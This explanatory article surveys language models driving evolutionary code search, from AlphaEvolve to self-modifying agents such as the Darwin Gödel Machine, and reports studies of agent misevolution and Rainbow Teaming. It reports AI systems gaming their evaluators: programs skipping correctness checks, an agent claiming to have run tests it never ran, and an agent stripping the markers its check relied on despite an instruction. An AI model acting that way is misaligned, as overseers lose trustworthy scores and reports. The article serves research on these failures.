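Lehman and colleagues also conclude from the stories that designers should look for loopholes as an adversary would, and regularly watch what their simulated solutions do instead of relying on the score. A few seconds of video would have exposed Sims's falling towers and the CoastRunners boat, but not Ofria's programs if it had been recorded in the test environment.

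## Systems in use: language models that drive evolutionary search

GenProg repaired software by random mutation, but most random changes to a program break it. Since 2023, researchers have increasingly had language models write the changes instead. In these hybrids, an evolutionary loop selects among proposals from a network trained by gradient descent. Google runs algorithms found by such a search in its data centres, and other groups have applied the idea to AI agents that rewrite their own code. When one of these systems games its score or becomes less safe, the cause could be the evolutionary loop, the evaluator that scores the proposals, or the language model.

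### The common design

A language model takes one or more existing programs and proposes a changed version. An evaluator runs the new version and scores it. An archive stores the results and supplies the programs for the model's next attempt. The same design works for prompts and for the code that turns a language model into an agent.

The archive usually keeps programs for variety as well as quality. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve can use a MAP-Elites grid with features such as program length, or several "islands", populations that evolve mostly separately. Both methods keep some unusual, lower-scoring programs available as parents.

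A mutation by a language model takes far more computation than a random one but is much more likely to work, because the model was trained on a great deal of human code and can use the results of earlier attempts. Its mutations also reflect whatever habits it acquired in training. The model's weights don't change during the search. As *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) points out, the discovery happens entirely while the model is in use.

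### One cycle of AlphaEvolve

FunSearch, a 2023 system, evolved single functions of up to 20 lines and needed millions of proposals. AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025), which followed it, evolves whole files with hundreds of lines and needs only thousands of proposals.

An example from Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, shows what such a search involves. The problem is to connect 50 points with as many lines as possible without creating a closed loop of three or four lines. The user writes a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluator. The starting program might add lines at random. The evaluator runs a program, looks for forbidden loops in the resulting network and returns the number of lines. The user also marks which parts of the code AlphaEvolve may change. One cycle then has four steps:

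1. AlphaEvolve picks a parent program from the archive, along with a few others for inspiration, and puts them into a prompt with their scores.
2. A language model proposes a change by quoting a passage of the parent's code and writing its replacement. It might replace the random choice with a rule that starts from the points with the fewest lines.
3. AlphaEvolve makes the change, and the evaluator runs the new program. Easy tests come first, so weak programs don't reach the expensive ones.
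4. If the result is promising, the program goes into the archive with its score and can become a parent.

If the parent's network had 150 lines and the child's has 158, the child is likely to become a parent in later cycles. The best possible network has 175 lines and is highly regular, so a short program can generate it. A search that adds or removes one line at a time may instead get stuck on an irregular network that no single change improves.

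Georgiev and colleagues mostly evolved programs that search for a solution. Each program had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best solution so far. One slow call to a language model could set off millions of trials that each took little compute. This adds an inner loop, but each evolved program stops when its time is up, so it doesn't go on learning in use.

On an easy problem, a cheap language model needed about twice as many calls as one that cost 15 to 30 times as much per token, so it beat the best published result for a few dollars. On a harder problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate solutions. Runs that mixed the two sometimes did better than runs with only the expensive model, perhaps because the cheap model's suggestions added variety.

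### What AlphaEvolve has found

Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices in the usual way takes 64 multiplications of single numbers. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it recursively reduces the 4 × 4 case to 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve evolved a gradient-based optimizer that found a method needing 48 for complex numbers, the first improvement in that setting in 56 years.

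Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known solution on about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%. Georgiev and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, extended the work to 67 problems and found that expert advice made a large difference. In one case, AlphaEvolve at first found only mediocre constructions. The researchers then told it that a certain better size was possible, but not how to reach it, and it eventually found several constructions of that size.

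Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that an evolved rule for assigning jobs to machines had been in use for over a year and recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. AlphaEvolve also made a key calculation in the training of Gemini, Google's language model, 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. Gemini models write AlphaEvolve's proposals, so the system slightly sped up the training of their successors.

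By May 2026, Google was using AlphaEvolve regularly to design its AI chips. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) lists many other uses. The system cut errors in detecting genetic variants by 30% by improving a model that corrects DNA sequencing errors. In power-grid planning, it raised the share of problems for which a neural network finds a workable solution from 14% to over 88%. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Google made AlphaEvolve generally available to cloud customers in July 2026, according to an update to a post by Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025).

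Most of these products are easier to control than an evolved agent, because people can inspect and test them before use and they don't change afterwards. The rule for assigning jobs is readable code, and a proposed change to a chip's circuit had to pass separate checks that the circuit still calculated correctly.

### Evaluators with leaks

Georgiev and colleagues observed that AlphaEvolve also exploited flaws in the set-up instead of solving the problem, which they call a "cheating phenomenon". Some evaluators tested a condition only at separate points when it had to hold everywhere. Suppose a curve must never fall below zero, and the evaluator checks 1,000 evenly spaced points on it. A curve that dips below zero only between those points will pass, and if dipping improves the score, the search will favour such curves. In other cases, the evaluator relied on answers from a cheap language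 model, which were sometimes wrong.

Setting up one of these mathematical problems took up to a few hours on average, but writing a sound evaluator can take much longer. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts work with AlphaEvolve, found that they spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and scores that led the system to valid solutions. They often didn't know a constraint was missing until a result violated it.

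The Tokyo company Sakana AI had to correct a published result because of such a leak. In February 2025, it announced the AI CUDA Engineer, in which language models wrote and evolved small programs for Nvidia's graphics processors. The evaluator was supposed to check that each program gave the right output and measure its speed. Sakana reported programs that ran 10 to 100 times faster than standard versions, but outside users soon found that one of them was actually slower. Sakana acknowledged that the system had found a flaw in the evaluation code that let some programs avoid the correctness check, and said it would strengthen the evaluation and revise its paper.

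A program that skips the calculation can easily be faster than any program that does it. Once one such program passes the check, selection for speed will favor it over all the programs that do the calculation, and the search will take it from the archive and give it to the language model as an example to build on.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) from Sakana, the University of British Columbia and the Vector Institute applied the same design to the agents that write the code. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. Their system replaced the proof with a test. Clune, a co-author, had proposed AI-generating algorithms six years earlier.

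The first agent was a language model with two simple tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. In each of 80 iterations, the system chose a parent agent from the archive. It proposed a new feature based on the parent's records of its attempts at benchmark tasks, and the parent added that feature to its own code. If the resulting agent could still edit code, it joined the archive. High-scoring agents with few offspring were most likely to be chosen as parents, but every agent in the archive had some chance. The language model's weights stayed fixed, so the search changed only the code around the model.

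On SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, the best agent's success rate rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The evolved agents could replace a specific piece of text instead of a whole file, and could choose the best of several attempts at a problem. Zhang and colleagues also tested versions of the system with parts removed. The Polyglot figures in the table are for a subset of 50 tasks, on which the first agent scored 14.0%.

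| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot subset |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| First agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The bottom row shows how easily a single line of descent gets stuck after a bad change. Going back to the best agent so far recovers 16.7 of the 27 points lost on SWE-bench, and letting weaker agents be parents too recovers the other 10.3. The best agent's ancestry included two dips in performance. When the first agent made all the changes, the result was 11 points lower, which suggests that the evolved agents had become better at improving code, including their own. Zhang and colleagues repeated the full system three times on Polyglot and got similar results, but they report no repeats for the reduced versions.

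Some improvements carried over to other models. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench with Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 19.0% to 59.5%. The agent that evolved on Polyglot with o3-mini raised the two Claude models' scores by little more than a percentage point each, so much of its original gain was probably specific to o3-mini.

Zhang and colleagues ran every agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment with time limits and restricted network access. They monitored the changes and recorded each agent's full ancestry. The agents could rewrite their own code but not the procedure that chose parents and maintained the archive. The researchers found no harmful behaviour in the main experiments, but warned that if a benchmark leaves out safety, self-modification could amplify misalignment from one generation to the next.

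Newer systems partly remove that separation. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents, whose procedure for making modifications can also be modified. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) covers the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is, not just by the agent's own score. A change that helped only after several generations could then survive, whether it was useful or harmful.

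### A perfect score without a solution

Zhang and colleagues also tried to use the system to fix a safety problem. With very long inputs, the language model sometimes wrote that it had run a test and the test had passed, when it had not run any test. The researchers scored agents from 0 to 2 by how well they avoided this. The agent's code added special markers whenever it really used a tool, and the evaluator treated copies of those markers in the model's own text as a sign that the model had faked tool use.

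Over 150 iterations, one lineage learned to detect pretended tool use and remove it from the output, reaching a score of 1.67. Another agent scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, but it still pretended to use tools. It had removed the markers that the check depended on, despite an instruction to leave them alone.

The evaluator was vulnerable because it relied on evidence that the agent's own code produced. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking code from the agents during self-modification, and they found this kind of exploit more often when the agents could see that code. But an agent could still defeat the hidden check by changing something the check needed.

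The evolutionary loop made the consequences worse because it chooses parents partly by score. Other things being equal, the agent that had disabled the check was more likely to reproduce than the one that had made real progress. The researchers found this out by reading the code change, which they could do because they had kept a record of every agent's ancestry.

### Agents that change without selection

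The Darwin Gödel Machine paper reports one clear exploit in a run designed to improve a particular behaviour. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) looked more broadly at whether agents become less safe as they improve, a problem they call misevolution. They studied four ways this can happen: further training of the model, accumulated memory, new tools, and changes to the agent's workflow.

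| Route and system | What the researchers measured | Before | After | With a safety instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, SE-Agent | Refusals of harmful coding requests | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory, AgentNet's method | Unsafe actions in service, sales, medicine and finance | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Workflow, AFlow | Refusals of harmful coding requests | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

The unsafe actions came from drawing the wrong lesson from experience. In a simulated customer-service job, an agent behaved well for about 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating for it, and began to offer refunds too freely. This is reward hacking without training, since the model's weights never changed. The instruction in the last column was for agents to treat memories as references rather than rules, or for the workflow to pay attention to safety. It helped in every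 case but never restored the original level.

Further training weakened safety in all the models tested. One computer-use agent refused harmful requests and avoided phishing sites before the training but did neither afterwards. In a separate 200-step run, safety declined gradually. The decline occurred even when the models' self-generated data contained nothing openly harmful. Additional safety training raised one model's rate of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%.

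The results for tools are also worrying, but they show carelessness rather than a loss of safety through evolution, because there is no earlier, safer version of the agent to compare with. Agents built on eight language models created a tool for one task and then reused it in a riskier one, and on average 65.5% of these cases were unsafe. When Shao and colleagues offered agents public software with hidden malicious code, the most cautious model refused it only 7.3% of the time. Asking that model to check for danger raised its refusal rate to 69.0%.

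Despite the name, most of these agents don't evolve in the strict sense. Strict evolution requires variants that inherit from parents and are selected to reproduce based on a score. AlphaEvolve, the AI CUDA Engineer and the Darwin Gödel Machine meet that definition. The memory systems in these tests instead add experiences to a store, and the tool-making agents add tools. The models in the training experiments learned by gradient methods, so their loss of safety is evidence about gradient training.

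AFlow comes closest to evolution, although it organizes its results as a search tree. It proposes changes to a workflow, tests them on programming problems and builds on the good ones. After 20 rounds, its best workflow generated three answers and combined them. The combining step tended to choose the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request was often the most dangerous one. The language model had not changed, so the change in behavior came from the workflow that the search had selected. The score measured only programming ability, so the change in behavior did not lower it.

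### Using the search to find faults

A method that finds loopholes can also help people close them. Lehman suggested using quality diversity algorithms this way, and there was already a precedent. In 2015, Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Clune used MAP-Elites to search for images that would mislead an image classifier. Each of the classifier's 1,000 categories was a cell, and an image's score was the classifier's confidence that it belonged to that category.

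When CPPNs generated the images, the search found pictures that the classifier labeled with a median confidence of 88%, though most looked like abstract patterns to people. The researchers also produced misleading images with gradients, so the weakness was in the classifier rather than the search method. After they retrained the classifier with the fooling images as an extra category, new searches reached a median confidence of only about 12%. Retraining did not fix a smaller network for handwritten digits, which new images continued to fool.

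Rainbow Teaming, introduced by Mikayel Samvelyan and colleagues in 2024, does something similar with language models. Its grid sorts prompts by the kind of harm they might cause and the style of persuasion they use. A language model rewrites a prompt from the archive to fit another cell, and the model under test answers it. A judge model then compares this answer with the answer to the prompt already in that cell to determine which is more harmful. The search found hundreds of effective prompts, with success rates above 90% on every model tested. Further training on these prompts made models safer without making them less capable in general.

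The grid is useful because a search for the single most effective prompt might return many versions of one trick, and a developer who blocked that trick would learn nothing about others. But the judge is another evaluator that can be wrong. If it labels harmless answers as harmful, the search will collect prompts that expose the judge's errors instead of the tested model's.

In Automated Capability Discovery (2025), Cong Lu, Shengran Hu and Clune had a model look for surprises without specifying the type of fault in advance. The model acts as a scientist, inventing tasks unlike those already in an archive and testing another model, or a copy of itself, on them. The system produced thousands of tasks and grouped the results into dozens of areas of ability and failure. The tasks do not compete for survival, so this is open-ended search but not evolution in the strict sense.

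Clune argues that such methods can also help patch the weaknesses they find. The results support this for known types of harm, because a developer can train on the examples and run the search again. The results are weaker evidence of overall safety, since a search may find nothing because it covered the wrong areas or used a poor judge.

### Recursive's first results

Recursive Superintelligence, which Clune co-founded, applies this kind of loop to AI research itself. In June 2026, it published *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*. The company's system comes up with an idea, writes the code to test it, checks whether the result holds up and uses the findings to guide its next experiment. It pursues many lines of research at once over long periods. It achieved the best results so far on three benchmarks: training a language model on a fixed budget, training a small model quickly, and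 speeding up programs for graphics processors.

These tasks all have clear numerical scores, which suits the method. The processor benchmark is also the kind of task on which Sakana's evaluator failed, so validating the ideas matters as much as the ideas themselves. A training method that only appears to work would be a more serious error than a false result in mathematics, because later experiments could build on it.

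Recursive says on its home page that the fastest path to superintelligence is AI that improves itself through open-ended algorithms, and that it will start with the science of AI. It also promises to prioritize safety, as Clune does in his essay.

David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal and Mila, told Foom that it was "completely wild and crazy" for research on self-improving AI to go ahead like this. Krueger thinks researchers treat it like an obscure mathematical puzzle and ignore its effects on society. Foom adds that older arguments that self-improvement is dangerous have largely not been updated for current systems. The published evidence on both sides is thin, because the early warnings were about hypothetical machines and the early results concern performance.

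### The loop, the evaluator or the model

Every exploit described here required a gap in the evaluator. Sakana's check could be avoided, the Darwin Gödel Machine's depended on markers that an agent could remove, and AFlow's did not measure safety. Closing these gaps would have prevented the failures without changing the loop or the model. But Georgiev and colleagues and the experts in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* often found such gaps only after the search had exploited them, so it is hard to close them in advance.

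The language model determines which gaps the search is likely to find. GenProg's programs came to delete the answer files by chance, while a language model can read code, work out what a check depends on and change it in one step. It can also ignore an instruction, as the agent that removed the markers did. Gradient training shaped those abilities and tendencies. Exploit rates differed widely between models in Thaman's tests, so using a different model in the same loop could change the result considerably.

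The evolutionary loop queries the model repeatedly and builds new proposals from earlier ones that scored well. If the model proposes an exploit once in 1,000 attempts, 3,000 proposals have a 95% chance of including at least one, and selection will then favour it. Drawing 3,000 independent answers and keeping the highest-scoring one would create the same problem, so it isn't peculiar to evolution.

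Inheritance matters when an exploit needs several steps. Suppose it takes three separate changes, and the model proposes each of them once in 100 attempts. An independent answer would contain all three only once in a million attempts, while an evolutionary search that kept each partial result and built on it would need about 300 proposals. This works only if the archive retains the partial results, and archives designed to preserve variety are good at that.

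Researchers could measure this by running the same model and evaluator for an equal number of proposals, with and without an archive, and then auditing the winners with a stricter check. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) argues that much simpler methods can match code evolution on performance. If simpler methods also produced as many exploits, most of the risk would come from the model and the evaluator. If the archive produced more exploits at the same level of real performance, the evolutionary loop would add a risk of its own.
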